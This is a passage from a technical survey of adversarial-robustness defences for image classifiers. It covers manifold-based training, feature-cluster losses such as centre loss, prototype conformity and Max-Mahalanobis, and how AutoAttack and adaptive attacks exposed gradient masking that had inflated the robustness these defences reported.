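| PGD, limit 2.5, 100 steps | 75.90% | 68.86% | 95.16% |

At the limit used in training, the Robust Manifold Defense was 4.4 percentage points more accurate than TRADES. More surprisingly, changes of size 2.5, which can turn six pixels from blank to full ink, lowered the Robust Manifold Defense's accuracy by only one point, compared with 14 for the PGD-trained classifier and 22 for TRADES.

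This could be real robustness, since the generated pairs may lie further apart than 1.5 and so train the classifier on larger changes. It could also be gradient masking, which is a reasonable suspicion when accuracy hardly falls as the attacker gets a much larger budget. PGD can't distinguish between the two because it depends on the gradients that masking would make unreliable, and Jalal and colleagues used no other type of attack on this classifier. AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, appeared a year later.

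No independent test of the 2019 classifier seems to have followed. The course project by Prakash and colleagues tested the earlier projection defence. They estimated its gradient numerically, by changing one pixel at a time by 0.001 and repeating the projection, and then attacked it with several steps of FGSM. With ε at 0.2, the defence misclassified nine of the 25 attacked digits (36%). Under single-step FGSM, it misclassified 24.7% of 150 images. Most of these errors probably had little to do with the attack, because their copy of the defence got 18.5% of 1,000 digits wrong when they changed just one randomly chosen pixel in each.

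### Faces

The second experiment used CelebA photographs, a GAN as the generator, and a classifier that labels each face as male or female. Jalal and colleagues first ran the pair search on an ordinarily trained classifier. They limited the squared distance between the two images, summed over roughly 12,300 colour values, to about 2.46. Of the pairs the search found, 93% were within the limit, and the classifier gave the two faces different labels in 57% of those. The faces often differed in small but meaningful ways, such as a trace of facial hair or slightly wider eyes.

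They then trained a classifier with a version of the full objective, which measures disagreement by the squared distance between the two outputs. Clean accuracy stayed at 97%. A new search against this classifier still found differently labelled pairs, but only 22% of the time. The two outputs in a pair were also much closer, with their average Kullback–Leibler divergence falling from 2.47 to 0.08. The classifier had become less confident about faces near the boundary between the two classes.

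Unlike the MNIST classifier, the defended CelebA system kept the projection step at test time:

| Attack | Ordinary classifier | Ordinary, with projection | Pair-trained, with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 84% | 90% |
| Pair search | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 1% | 82% | 86% |
| PGD, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 70% | 84% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 0% | 62% | 75% |

The systems in the last two columns both use projection, so comparing them shows the effect of training on pairs. This training raised accuracy under PGD by about 13 points and recovered some of the clean accuracy lost to projection. Under FGSM at ε = 0.1, which the table leaves out, the classifier trained on pairs did worse than the ordinary one, with 77% accuracy compared with 80%.

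The absolute figures are less reliable. The ordinary classifier with projection scored 70% under PGD but 0% under the pair search, so PGD evidently did not find the worst images. The 0% assumes a perfect projection. When Jalal and colleagues actually ran the search for latent codes, none of the generated pairs changed the final label, because the projection never returned exactly the intended image. The 90% under the pair search is also hard to reconcile with the 22% of pairs that still got different labels, unless the two figures measure different things.

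Jalal and colleagues say the main limitation of their approach is that it needs a good generator. They tested it on digits and on a two-class face problem, and reported no results for CIFAR-10, the usual benchmark for adversarial training.

### Dual manifold adversarial training

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, applied the idea to more varied photographs. To avoid the problem of the imperfect generator, they built a data set in which η is zero. They trained StyleGAN, a GAN known for realistic images, on 69,480 photographs from ten broad classes of ImageNet. Then they replaced each photograph with its projection onto the generator's range, measuring closeness partly with LPIPS, the learned measure of visual similarity. Every image in the resulting data set, OM-ImageNet, lies exactly on a known manifold and has a known latent code.

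Their method, called DMAT, doesn't search for free pairs. It starts from the code $z_i$ of a labelled training image and attacks the image in two ways:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big\{ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty < \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(G(z_i)+\delta), y_i\big) + \max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty < \rho} L\big(f_\theta(G(z_i+\lambda)), y_i\big) \Big\}$$

The change δ alters the pixels by at most 4/255 and usually takes the image off the manifold. The change λ alters the latent code by at most 0.02 and keeps the image on the manifold. Training on λ alone is the on-manifold training that Stutz and colleagues had used to improve accuracy on simpler images.

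Lin and colleagues compared the four possible combinations on OM-ImageNet. Both PGD attacks in the table took 50 steps. None of the classifiers was trained on changes with an $\ell_2$ limit or on the fog attack, which lays an adversarially chosen haze over the image.

| Training | Clean | PGD on pixels | PGD on latent codes | Fog | $\ell_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% | 0.03% | 1.70% |
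| Pixel attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% | 19.76% | 41.98% |
| Latent attacks | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% | 22.39% | 5.92% |
| Both (DMAT) | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% | 31.78% | 51.36% |

Training on latent attacks alone gave almost no protection against pixel attacks, even though the generator was perfect for this data. This confirms the gap in the argument of Jalal and colleagues: a classifier can be fairly stable along the manifold and still fail just beside it. Training on both kinds of attack raised clean accuracy by almost five points over training on pixel attacks alone, but lowered accuracy under PGD by about one point. The drop was about two points (36.66% compared with 38.80%) when an image counted as correct only if the classifier labelled it correctly under FGSM, PGD and a third gradient attack.

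The gains on unfamiliar attacks were larger, about 12 percentage points for fog and 9 for the $\ell_2$ attack. The gain was smaller for an attack that imitates snow, where accuracy rose from 46.39% to 51.19%, and accuracy under an attack on the image's JPEG compression was still only 14.31%. Adding latent attacks to TRADES produced a similar trade-off. Accuracy under pixel PGD fell from 46.06% to 42.57%, while accuracy under fog rose from 18.14% to 30.64%.

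Testing only on generated images might favour a method that trains on the same generator, so Lin and colleagues also tested the classifiers on the original photographs. DMAT scored 74.72% on clean photographs, compared with 71.08% for training on pixel attacks. Its score was slightly lower under PGD (34.63% compared with 37.32%) but much higher under fog (36.25% compared with 23.28%).

These figures are easier to believe than those of most projection defences. The classifier is an ordinary network with no purifier in front, so the attacks could use its gradient directly. Lin and colleagues also don't claim any gain from DMAT on the standard pixel attack. Still, all their pixel attacks within the 4/255 limit were gradient-based, and they did not use AutoAttack.

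### ATLD: a discriminator in place of a generator

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Model Robustness with Latent Distribution Locally and Globally*, also wanted training examples that reflect the shape of the whole data set, but they used feature vectors instead of a generator. They argue that PGD may distort the structure of the data because it pushes each image towards the decision boundary separately. Their method, Adversarial Training with Latent Distribution (ATLD), uses a discriminator $D$ to estimate the probability that a feature vector $h(x)$ comes from an attacked image.

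For each training image, the method looks for the change that makes the features look most like those of an attacked image:

$$x^{\mathrm{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \log D(h(x'))$$

This step doesn't use the image's label, so the change isn't aimed at any particular class boundary. The classifier then trains to label $x^{\mathrm{adv}}$ correctly and to make its features indistinguishable from clean ones, while the discriminator trains to tell adversarial and clean features apart. Because the features form a separate group for each class, the discriminator also learns to predict the class, which helps it compare the groups properly.

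ATLD adds a correction at test time. It moves the input one step in the direction that makes its features look cleaner:

$$x^{t} = x - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log D(h(x))\big)$$

This is a form of purification guided by the classifier's features. Qian and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They reported a clean accuracy of 90.78% and a robust accuracy of 70.60% under AutoAttack for a version that halves the correction when the discriminator's confidence is low. Standard adversarial training scored 44.04% in the same comparison.

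Qian and colleagues' own results included warning signs. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, ATLD with the full correction classified 85.85% of clean images correctly but 89.07% of images under FGSM, although an attack shouldn't make a classifier more accurate. They also ran an adaptive attack on the classifier and the discriminator together. On CIFAR-10 it left 80.4% accuracy, slightly more than the 79.48% under plain PGD with the same number of steps, even though the adaptive attack used more information.

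Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested ATLD along with eight other defences that run an optimisation on each input. Attacks computed on ATLD's underlying classifier transferred to the full defence less well than attacks computed on a different network, which suggested masked gradients. They therefore gave their PGD-style attack 100 restarts and changed the code so that gradients could flow through the correction, which was straightforward because the correction is a single differentiable step.

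| ATLD on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Reported robust accuracy | Measured by Croce and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier without the correction | 65.40% (CW, 100 steps) | 7.7% |
| Full defence | 65.07% | 12.6% |

(The 65.07% comes from the version of the paper that Croce and colleagues tested.) The correction therefore added about five points to a classifier that had almost no robustness. The bare classifier's low figure also counts against the training method, because training on examples chosen to fool a discriminator evidently did not prepare the classifier for examples chosen to fool the classifier itself. None of the other defences they tested clearly improved a classifier that was already robust, and four made such a classifier weaker.

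### An autoencoder inside adversarial training

Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection*, brought the projection step back and trained the classifier behind it. They first train an autoencoder $M$ to reproduce clean images, as in MagNet. They then keep $M$ fixed in front of the classifier during adversarial training, so that both the attack and the update of the weights go through it:

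$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(M(x+\delta)), y\big) \Big]$$

They do the same for adversarial distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate the outputs of a larger, robust "teacher" on attacked images. They place the autoencoder in front of both networks.

Li and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the defence raised the accuracy of a PGD-trained ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized network, from 48.45% to 82.20% under AutoAttack. With AdaAD, one of the distillation methods, accuracy rose from 51.15% to 85.15%. But these are not white-box results in the usual sense. They state that the defence depends on the attacker not knowing about the autoencoder. An attacker who knew of it could target the autoencoder and the classifier as one network, which would greatly weaken the protection.

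Transfer attacks show that the headline figures mean little. Li and colleagues computed adversarial examples on a separately trained ResNet-34 and tested the defended ResNet-18 on them.

| Attack | PGD training | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.75% | 82.34% |
| FGSM | 58.72% | 79.21% |
| PGD | 53.51% | 82.19% |
| AutoAttack | 48.45% | 82.20% |
| PGD, transferred from ResNet-34 | 61.27% | 61.13% |
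| AutoAttack, transferred from ResNet-34 | 61.94% | 63.96% |

An attacker who knew nothing about the defended network cut its accuracy to 61.13%, so its true robust accuracy can't be higher than that. Under transferred PGD, the autoencoder made no difference. Among the direct attacks, single-step FGSM did more damage than PGD or AutoAttack, when it should have done less. The most likely explanation is that the direct attacks ran on the classifier without its autoencoder, so they didn't test the system that would be deployed.

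The same reversal is clearer in a student trained by plain distillation. The autoencoder raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 1.86% to 77.74%, but its accuracy under FGSM with the autoencoder was only 64.52%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, the autoencoder raised the PGD-trained model's accuracy under AutoAttack by 14.5 points, and there too PGD did more damage than AutoAttack.

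The autoencoder is unlikely to be a good model of natural images. For CIFAR-10 it has three layers, each with three filters of 3 by 3 pixels, or about 250 parameters in total. It has no short latent code, and each output pixel depends only on a small patch of the input. It can blur or recolour an image slightly, but it has too few parameters to store what cats and trucks look like. Li and colleagues find that the average internal activity of the defended network is more similar for clean and attacked images, but one would also expect this if the attacks had failed.

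They list DiffPure at 46.84% under PGD and their own method, with a classifier of the same size, at 84.66%. The comparison is unfair to DiffPure because its 46.84% comes from Lee and Kim's white-box attack.

To keep attackers from knowing which autoencoder is in use, Li and colleagues suggest training many from random starting points and picking one at random, with others in reserve in case an attacker discovers it. MagNet used the same precaution, but Carlini and Wagner still defeated it.

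## Do tight clusters of clean features make a classifier robust?

The simplest cluster defence trains a classifier to group the features of each class of clean images, for example 3s in one place and 8s in another, in the hope that a small change to a 3 can't move its features into the other cluster. It needs no generator or adversarial examples. Unlike adversarial training, it adds little computation to training and barely affects clean accuracy. Three defences from 2019 used this approach and looked fairly robust in their original tests. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on them in 2020, all three had a robust accuracy below 1%.

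### Centre loss

The idea comes from face recognition. A face-recognition system has to compare people who were not in its training data, so instead of choosing from a fixed list of names, it checks whether the feature vectors of two photographs are close enough to show the same person. Cross-entropy suits this task badly because it only requires the classes to be separable. *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition* (Wen, Zhang et al., 2016) trained a network on MNIST with two-dimensional feature vectors so that they could be plotted. The ten digits were separable, but the features of each digit were widely scattered.

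To reduce the scatter, they gave each class $y$ a centre $c_y$ in feature space and added a penalty for distance from it:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i \| h(x_i) - c_{y_i} \|_2^2$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy and λ sets the weight of the penalty, which is the centre loss. Ideally, each centre would be the average of its class's features, but recomputing that average over the whole training set after every update would take too long. Wen and colleagues instead move each centre part of the way towards the features in the current batch:

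$$c_j \leftarrow c_j - \alpha\, \frac{\sum_{i:\, y_i = j} \big(c_j - h(x_i)\big)}{1 + n_j}$$

$n_j$ is the number of images of class $j$ in the batch. If α is 0.5 and the batch contains four images of the digit 3, the centre for that digit moves 40% of the way to their average.

Centre loss can't work alone, because a network can reduce it to zero by mapping every image and every centre to zero, which makes the network useless. Cross-entropy prevents this by keeping the classes apart. Adding centre loss to cross-entropy raised accuracy from 97.37% to 99.28% on a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person.

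Centre loss barely improved robustness in tests by Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019). In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, they trained CIFAR-10 networks with several losses and attacked them with 50 steps of PGD at 8/255. The network with centre loss kept 4.3% accuracy, compared with 3.6% for cross-entropy alone. They attribute this to the moving centres, which force the network to trade off pulling each class together against keeping the classes apart, so its clusters never become very tight.

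### The prototype conformity loss

In *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to classes that lie too close together in feature space. The feature vectors that an attacker can produce from one 3 without exceeding the limit ε fill a region around the original's features, which Mustafa and colleagues call the adversarial polytope. If the regions around threes never overlap with those around eights, no change the attacker is allowed to make can confuse the two. They add that robustness is guaranteed if the closest images of different classes lie further apart than twice the radius of these regions.

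They designed the prototype conformity loss to create such gaps. For each image, it combines three kinds of distance:

$$L_{\mathrm{PC}} = \sum_i \Big[ \underbrace{\|h(x_i)-c_{y_i}\|_2}_{\text{to own centre}} - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq y_i} \Big( \underbrace{\|h(x_i)-c_j\|_2}_{\text{to other centres}} + \underbrace{\|c_{y_i}-c_j\|_2}_{\text{between centres}} \Big)\Big]$$

Here $k$ is the number of classes. Training lowers the loss, so it shrinks the distance to the image's own centre, which has a plus sign, and increases the other distances, which have minus signs. The features of a 3 therefore move towards the centre for threes and away from the other nine centres, and the centre for threes also moves away from those nine.

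Suppose the features of an image of a 3 lie at a distance of 1 from their own centre and an average of 9 from the other centres, and the centre for threes lies 10 from the others. The image then contributes 1 − 9 − 10 = −18 to the loss. If the network doubles every feature and every centre, the contribution falls to −36, but each image's nearest centre stays the same. Training can therefore lower this loss by enlarging the whole feature space, which does not make the classifier more robust.

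Mustafa and colleagues apply the loss at several depths, so that the classes start to separate before the last layer. At each intermediate depth, a small side branch condenses the features into a shorter vector, which has its own set of class centres. Their CIFAR-10 classifier, a 110-layer ResNet, had 200 epochs of ordinary training, then 300 with the extra loss.

With ε at 0.03, slightly below 8/255, accuracy under PGD was 0.01% without the extra loss. It rose to 13.6% with the loss on the last feature layer only, to 20.7% with the loss at two depths and to 27.2% with it at three. Applying the loss to the first layer alone gave no robustness and cut clean accuracy from 90.8% to 74.3%. A version also trained on PGD examples scored 46.7% under PGD.

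Mustafa and colleagues ran the usual checks for gradient masking, and the defence passed. PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM, white-box attacks lowered it more than attacks transferred from another network, and accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation limit grew. They also attacked the full training loss, including the class centres, and accuracy hardly changed, at 27.1%.

But their PGD took only ten steps, each a tenth of ε. A pixel that started at one end of its allowed range could therefore get no further than its original value, in the middle of the range. The attack couldn't reach most of the allowed images, so it is a weak basis for any of these checks.

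### Preset centres

Pang and colleagues fix the centres before training and drop cross-entropy altogether. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre loss is half the squared distance from an image's features to the preset centre $\mu_y$ of its class:

$$L_{\mathrm{MMC}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\| h(x) - \mu_y \|_2^2$$

This resembles centre loss, but the features can't collapse to a single point because the centres don't move. All the centres have the same length, which Pang and colleagues set to 10, and they are arranged so that the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. Two centres form the ends of a line segment, three form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes, every pair of centres is 14.9 apart. The classifier assigns an image to the class with the nearest centre.

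Pang and colleagues motivate this loss with earlier theoretical work showing that learning a robust classifier can require far more training images than learning an ordinary one. To make do with the existing images, they try to pack the features more densely, so that each image has many neighbours of its own class. They argue that cross-entropy works against this because it depends only on the differences between the class scores. A network can keep lowering it by pushing features further out, where they spread thinly.

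With the Max-Mahalanobis loss, all the images of a class that have a loss of $C$ lie on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{2C}$ around the class centre. Pang and colleagues show that the density of features there is proportional to

$$\frac{N_k\, p_k(C)}{C^{(d-1)/2}}$$

where $N_k$ is the number of training images in class $k$, $p_k(C)$ describes how many of them have a loss near $C$, and $d$ is the length of the feature vector. As training lowers $C$, the sphere shrinks and the density rises steeply.

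It isn't clear why this density should make the classifier robust. Halving every feature and every centre would multiply the density by $2^d$ without changing any decisions. Packing the features together also gives the network no new images to learn from.

Still, the first results looked good. Under 50 steps of PGD at 8/255, a 32-layer network kept 24.8% accuracy, compared with 18.4% when its centres pointed in random directions. A 110-layer network kept 31.4%. Both networks had clean accuracy within about one percentage point of ordinary training.

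Pang and colleagues adapted PGD to their loss so that it pushed the features away from their own centre. They also used SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the classifier's outputs on many random variations of an image. The 32-layer network's accuracy was 57% with 128 variations per step and 37% with 8,192, close to its 36.0% under ten steps of PGD. They took the similarity between the last two results as evidence against gradient masking, although accuracy was still falling at the largest number of variations they tried.

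### Kernelised manifold mapping

Taghanaki, Abhishek and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations*, tighten the clusters by changing the network's layers instead of its loss. They start from the view that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Their remedy is to add units that respond to the distance between a feature vector $h$ and a learned centre $c_k$:

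$$\phi_k = e^{-\beta_k D_k}, \qquad D_k = (h - c_k)^{T}\, \Psi^{-1} (h - c_k)$$

The learned matrix Ψ lets the distance weight some directions more than others, and $\beta_k$ sets how quickly a unit's output falls with distance. The output is 1 at the unit's centre and close to 0 far away, where a small change in the features hardly affects it. Each layer passes on weighted sums of these outputs alongside its ordinary features. Each centre belongs to a unit rather than a class, and the whole network trains with cross-entropy on clean images.

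The clusters became tighter. On MNIST, Taghanaki and colleagues found that the silhouette score rose from 0.26 to 0.43. This score compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, and has a maximum of 1.

The new units also raised accuracy under attack. Under a ten-step attack with momentum at ε = 0.3, the network's accuracy was 64.25%, compared with about 0.5% without the units. Taghanaki and colleagues presented its 70.9% accuracy under SPSA as evidence that the defence did not depend on gradient masking. Accuracy under PGD was 81.6%, but that test used ε = 0.1, a third of the usual limit.

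### The re-test with AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's results for the three defences are below, with perturbation limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. The two PGD rows use AutoAttack's own versions of PGD, which take 100 steps.

| Attack | Prototype conformity, CIFAR-10 | Max-Mahalanobis, CIFAR-10 | Kernelised mapping, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.16% | 93.52% | 98.86% |
| As originally reported | 32.32% | 31.4% | 64.25% |
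| PGD on cross-entropy | 8.16% | 89.48% | 30.50% |
| PGD on the DLR loss | 1.13% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FAB | 0.71% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Square Attack | 33.91% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| All four (AutoAttack) | 0.28% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The reported 32.32% does not appear in Mustafa and colleagues' tables. It is closer to their 27.2% without adversarial training than to their 46.7% with it, so the re-tested network was probably trained on clean images only. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.0% accuracy in the same CIFAR-10 re-test.

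The original tests were flawed in different ways. For the prototype conformity loss, the original ten-step attack was too weak. A longer attack on ordinary cross-entropy cut accuracy to 8.16%, which was almost enough to break the defence completely.

The kernelised mapping shows clear signs of gradient masking. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 0.00%, while PGD on cross-entropy left it at 30.50%. This is probably because a unit that hardly responds to small changes far from its centre also has almost no gradient there, so the property that Taghanaki and colleagues wanted for robustness makes the attacker's search harder. Croce and Hein also found that steps of twice the perturbation limit worked better on this network than their automatic step size, and they liken PGD with such large steps to a random search. SPSA, another gradient-free attack, had failed to expose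 the problem, so the failure of one such attack doesn't rule out masking.

The Max-Mahalanobis network is the most extreme case. An attack using the cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy by only four points, but the same kind of attack with a different loss lowered it to zero.

### Why cross-entropy gradients vanish

Suppose a classifier has only two classes, with a score of $s_y$ for the true class and $s_o$ for the other. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is then

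$$\nabla_x L = -\,p_o\, \nabla_x (s_y - s_o), \qquad p_o = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,s_y - s_o}}$$

where $p_o$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong class. If the scores differ by 20, this probability is about 2 in a billion. Dividing both scores by 10 reduces the gap to 2 and raises the probability to 0.12. The classifier makes exactly the same decisions as before, but the gradient is now almost six million times larger.

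PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic even a tiny gradient would be enough. But computers usually store gradients in single precision, which rounds very small values to zero. Zero has no sign, so the attack leaves the pixel unchanged.

The Max-Mahalanobis centres are so far apart that the wrong classes' probabilities almost inevitably round to zero in single precision. Centres 14.9 apart have a squared distance of 222. If the classifier scores each class by minus the squared distance to its centre, an image whose features lie exactly on their own centre scores 0 for its own class and −222 for every other. Each wrong class then gets a probability of about $10^{-96}$, while single precision can't represent anything much below $10^{-45}$. When Tramèr and colleagues inspected the defence, they found that the largest score was usually near 0 and the rest were near −200.

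To avoid the problem, Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR loss ("logits" is another name for the class scores):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{s_y - \max_{i \neq y} s_i}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}}$$

Here $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The loss is negative while the classifier is right and becomes positive once another class overtakes the true one. If the true class scores 0 and the next two classes score −200 and −220, the loss is −200/220, or about −0.91. If the network divides all its scores by 100, the loss doesn't change, because the top and bottom of the fraction shrink by the same factor. AutoAttack uses a version that targets one wrong class at a time and tries up to nine of them.

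Across the deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested, PGD with this targeted loss never fell more than 12 percentage points short of the best single attack. PGD with cross-entropy fell short by as much as 89 points, on the Max-Mahalanobis network.

A network can have some robustness even if its gradient vanishes. Croce and Hein give the example of a CIFAR-10 classifier by Atzmon and colleagues, in which nearly all the entries of the gradient were zero. PGD on cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%. AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%, so the network was about half as robust as the PGD result suggested, but still substantially robust.

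### Aiming at another centre

Tramèr and colleagues broke the Max-Mahalanobis defence without a scale-free loss. They first tried dividing the class scores by a constant, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 24% to 18%. Then they ignored the scores and attacked the rule that the classifier actually uses. Since the predicted class is the one with the nearest centre, they minimised

$$\| h(x) - \mu_i \|_2^2$$

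for each wrong class $i$ in turn. With changes of up to 0.031, about 8/255, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

They describe the original evaluation as lacking adaptive attacks, but Pang and colleagues did report some. Their main one maximised the distance between an image's features and the centre of its class, which doesn't guarantee a wrong label. Suppose the features start at that centre, at length 10, and the attack doubles them to length 20 in the same direction. They are now 10 from their own centre, so the loss has risen from 0 to 50. But they are 23 from every other centre, so the classifier still gives the right answer.

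Pang and colleagues also ran an attack that moved the features towards the centre of a target class, the same objective Tramèr and colleagues used. The 32-layer network kept 26.6% accuracy under this attack. Tramèr and colleagues tried every wrong class as the target, which presumably explains much of the difference between the two results.

### What clean features leave open

These methods enforce or encourage global compactness among clean images but do not enforce local compactness. The training loss does not include altered images, so an altered image's features can end up far from those of the original.

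The theorem by Anders and colleagues applies here too, because one could add to each feature a function that is zero on the data manifold. Every clean image would keep its features and every loss described above its value, but images just off the manifold could get completely different features. The AutoAttack results show that the trained networks did have directions like this, in which a small step changes the features sharply.

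The directions don't need to be very steep. In the Max-Mahalanobis network, the boundary between two classes lies about 7.5 from each centre. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.74. If the network stretches that change by a factor of 4.3 in the right direction, the features move from their own centre to the boundary. Once the cluster of clean features is small, shrinking it further does not shorten this distance much.

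Mustafa and colleagues' guarantee has the same gap. It depends on how the distance between classes compares with the size of the region an attacker can reach, but their loss measures only the distance. Training can lower the loss by stretching the feature space, which enlarges the reachable regions along with the distances between classes.

Tight clusters may still make attacks slightly harder. Pang and colleagues used the CW attack, which looks for the smallest successful change, and found an average $\ell_2$ size of 0.17 for the Max-Mahalanobis network, compared with 0.07 for ordinary training. This is far less than the 0.63 that an adversarially trained network required, and the true minimum is probably even smaller, because the attack has failed in other cases on such networks. Tramèr and colleagues also say that some versions of the techniques they broke may improve robustness, but that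 showing this takes a strong adaptive evaluation.

### Would larger gaps help?

Serban, Poll and Visser (2021), in *Deep Repulsive Prototypes for Adversarial Robustness*, accept that compact clusters are not enough, citing the attacks by Tramèr and colleagues. They argue that the classes also need much more space between them. They criticise Mustafa and colleagues for learning the class centres during training, and instead place the centres before training, calling them repulsive prototypes.

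The placement uses gradient descent to increase the distances between all pairs of prototypes, in an output space of 100 numbers for the ten CIFAR-10 classes. In effect, it maximises

$$\sum_{i \neq j} d(p_i, p_j)$$

where $p_i$ is the prototype of class $i$ and $d$ is the chosen distance. This sum has no upper limit, so the prototypes keep moving apart for as long as the procedure runs. Serban and colleagues stop after 100 rounds, then train a ResNet-18 on clean images to bring its output close to the prototype of the right class.

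Larger distances alone are unlikely to help. The Max-Mahalanobis centres already have the widest possible angles for ten classes, so no arrangement of the same length keeps every pair further apart. Increasing the distances further requires longer centre vectors, and a network can match these by scaling up its output, which enlarges the effect of an attack by the same factor.

Serban and colleagues also expect robustness to larger attacks because the prototypes lie further apart than ε. But ε limits changes to pixels, and the prototypes are points in the output space, so the two distances can't be compared without knowing how much a change in the image can move the network's output.

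Their results on CIFAR-10 were better than those of the earlier defences. Accuracy was 92.0% on clean images, and at 8/255 it was 51.3% under 20 steps of PGD and 48.4% under 100 steps. The most robust adversarially trained network in their comparison had 56.6% under PGD but only 84.9% on clean images. The result was sensitive to the training settings, and short runs with various output sizes gave between 37% and 49%. Training for too long lowered robust accuracy while clean accuracy stayed stable, so they used a low learning rate and stopped early.

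To check for gradient masking, they computed attacks on an ordinary ResNet-18 and transferred them to the network with repulsive prototypes. That network kept 72.5% accuracy, well above its white-box accuracy and close to the 75.1% of an adversarially trained network. They also argue that masking is unlikely because their method adds no random step and doesn't transform the input, but the Max-Mahalanobis loss does neither and its gradients still vanished.

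When Serban and colleagues doubled the perturbation limit to 16/255, their network kept more than 60% of its robust accuracy, a smaller drop than for the adversarially trained network. They also present this as a strength, but it could equally mean that the PGD attack made poor use of the higher limit. They did not run AutoAttack, although it was available by then. Nor did they run an attack that moves the output towards each of the other prototypes, which would be the natural test for this design because it cut the accuracy of the similar Max-Mahalanobis defence to below 0.5%.

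## How are adversarial features pulled into the cluster of their class?

Tight clusters of clean images don't make a classifier robust, partly because the training loss never includes altered images. The obvious fix is to generate adversarial examples during training and apply the cluster penalty to them too. Adversarial training shows the classifier an altered 3 with the label 3, but only trains it to give the right answer. The features of the altered 3 can therefore end up just inside the region for threes, far from those of the clean 3. The cluster penalty pulls them further into that region.

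Since 2018, several groups have tried penalties that pull adversarial features towards the cluster of their class. In the most reliable comparison, one such penalty raised the robust accuracy of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 by about three percentage points. Other reported gains shrank or disappeared under stronger attacks. Larger networks and more training data have raised robust accuracy far more than these penalties have.

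### Local compactness

The Adversary Divergence Reduction Network, a method by Bui and colleagues, uses PGD to attack each batch of images, as in ordinary adversarial training. But it trains the classifier on the clean and attacked images together, with several penalties added to the cross-entropy.

The local compactness penalty is the average distance between the features of an image $x$ and those of its attacked version $x_a$:

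$$L_{\mathrm{local}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{x_a} \big[ \|h(x) - h(x_a)\|_p \big]$$

Here $p$ selects the type of distance. PGD chooses $x_a$ to raise the classification loss, so the penalty can miss changes that move the features further but leave the label alone. (Dai and colleagues later penalised the largest possible movement, which they call variation.)

The local penalty compares each image only with its own altered versions, so it doesn't limit the distance between two different threes. A network could give every training image its own small region of feature space, with threes and eights scattered at random. The altered versions of each training image would stay in its region and get the right label, so the local penalty would be close to zero. But a new three from the test set would have no region of its own, and the nearest one might belong to an eight. Bui and colleagues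 warn about this spreading.

### Global compactness

To hold each class together, they add a penalty on pairs of training images:

$$L_{\mathrm{global}} = \mathbb{E}_{i,j} \big[ w_{ij}\, \|h(x_i) - h(x_j)\|_p \big], \qquad w_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i = y_j \\ -0.01 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The negative weight rewards distance between images of different classes. The method computes the penalty within each batch because comparing all pairs in the training set would take too long.

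The two weights look lopsided, but a batch contains many more pairs from different classes than from the same class. With ten equally common classes, only about a tenth of the pairs match. If $d_s$ is the average distance within a class and $d_o$ the average distance between classes, the penalty is roughly

$$0.1\, d_s - 0.009\, d_o$$

If these distances are 2 and 10, the penalty is 0.2 − 0.09 = 0.11. If the weight for different classes were −1, the penalty would be 0.2 − 9 = −8.8, and the network could lower it without limit by enlarging the whole feature space. The prototype conformity loss of Mustafa and colleagues has this flaw. The small weight avoids the flaw unless different classes lie more than about eleven times as far apart as images of the same class.

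### Keeping boundaries out of the clusters

Compact clusters help only if the last layers place decision boundaries between the clusters. Bui and colleagues therefore add two penalties based on the clustering assumption, under which a decision boundary should not cut through a dense region of data.

One penalty is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, for both clean and attacked images. Entropy is high near a boundary, where the classifier splits its probability between classes, and low where one class gets most of the probability. Lowering it moves the boundaries away from the images. The other penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions for an image and for its attacked version, which makes a boundary less likely to run between the two. TRADES uses a very similar penalty.

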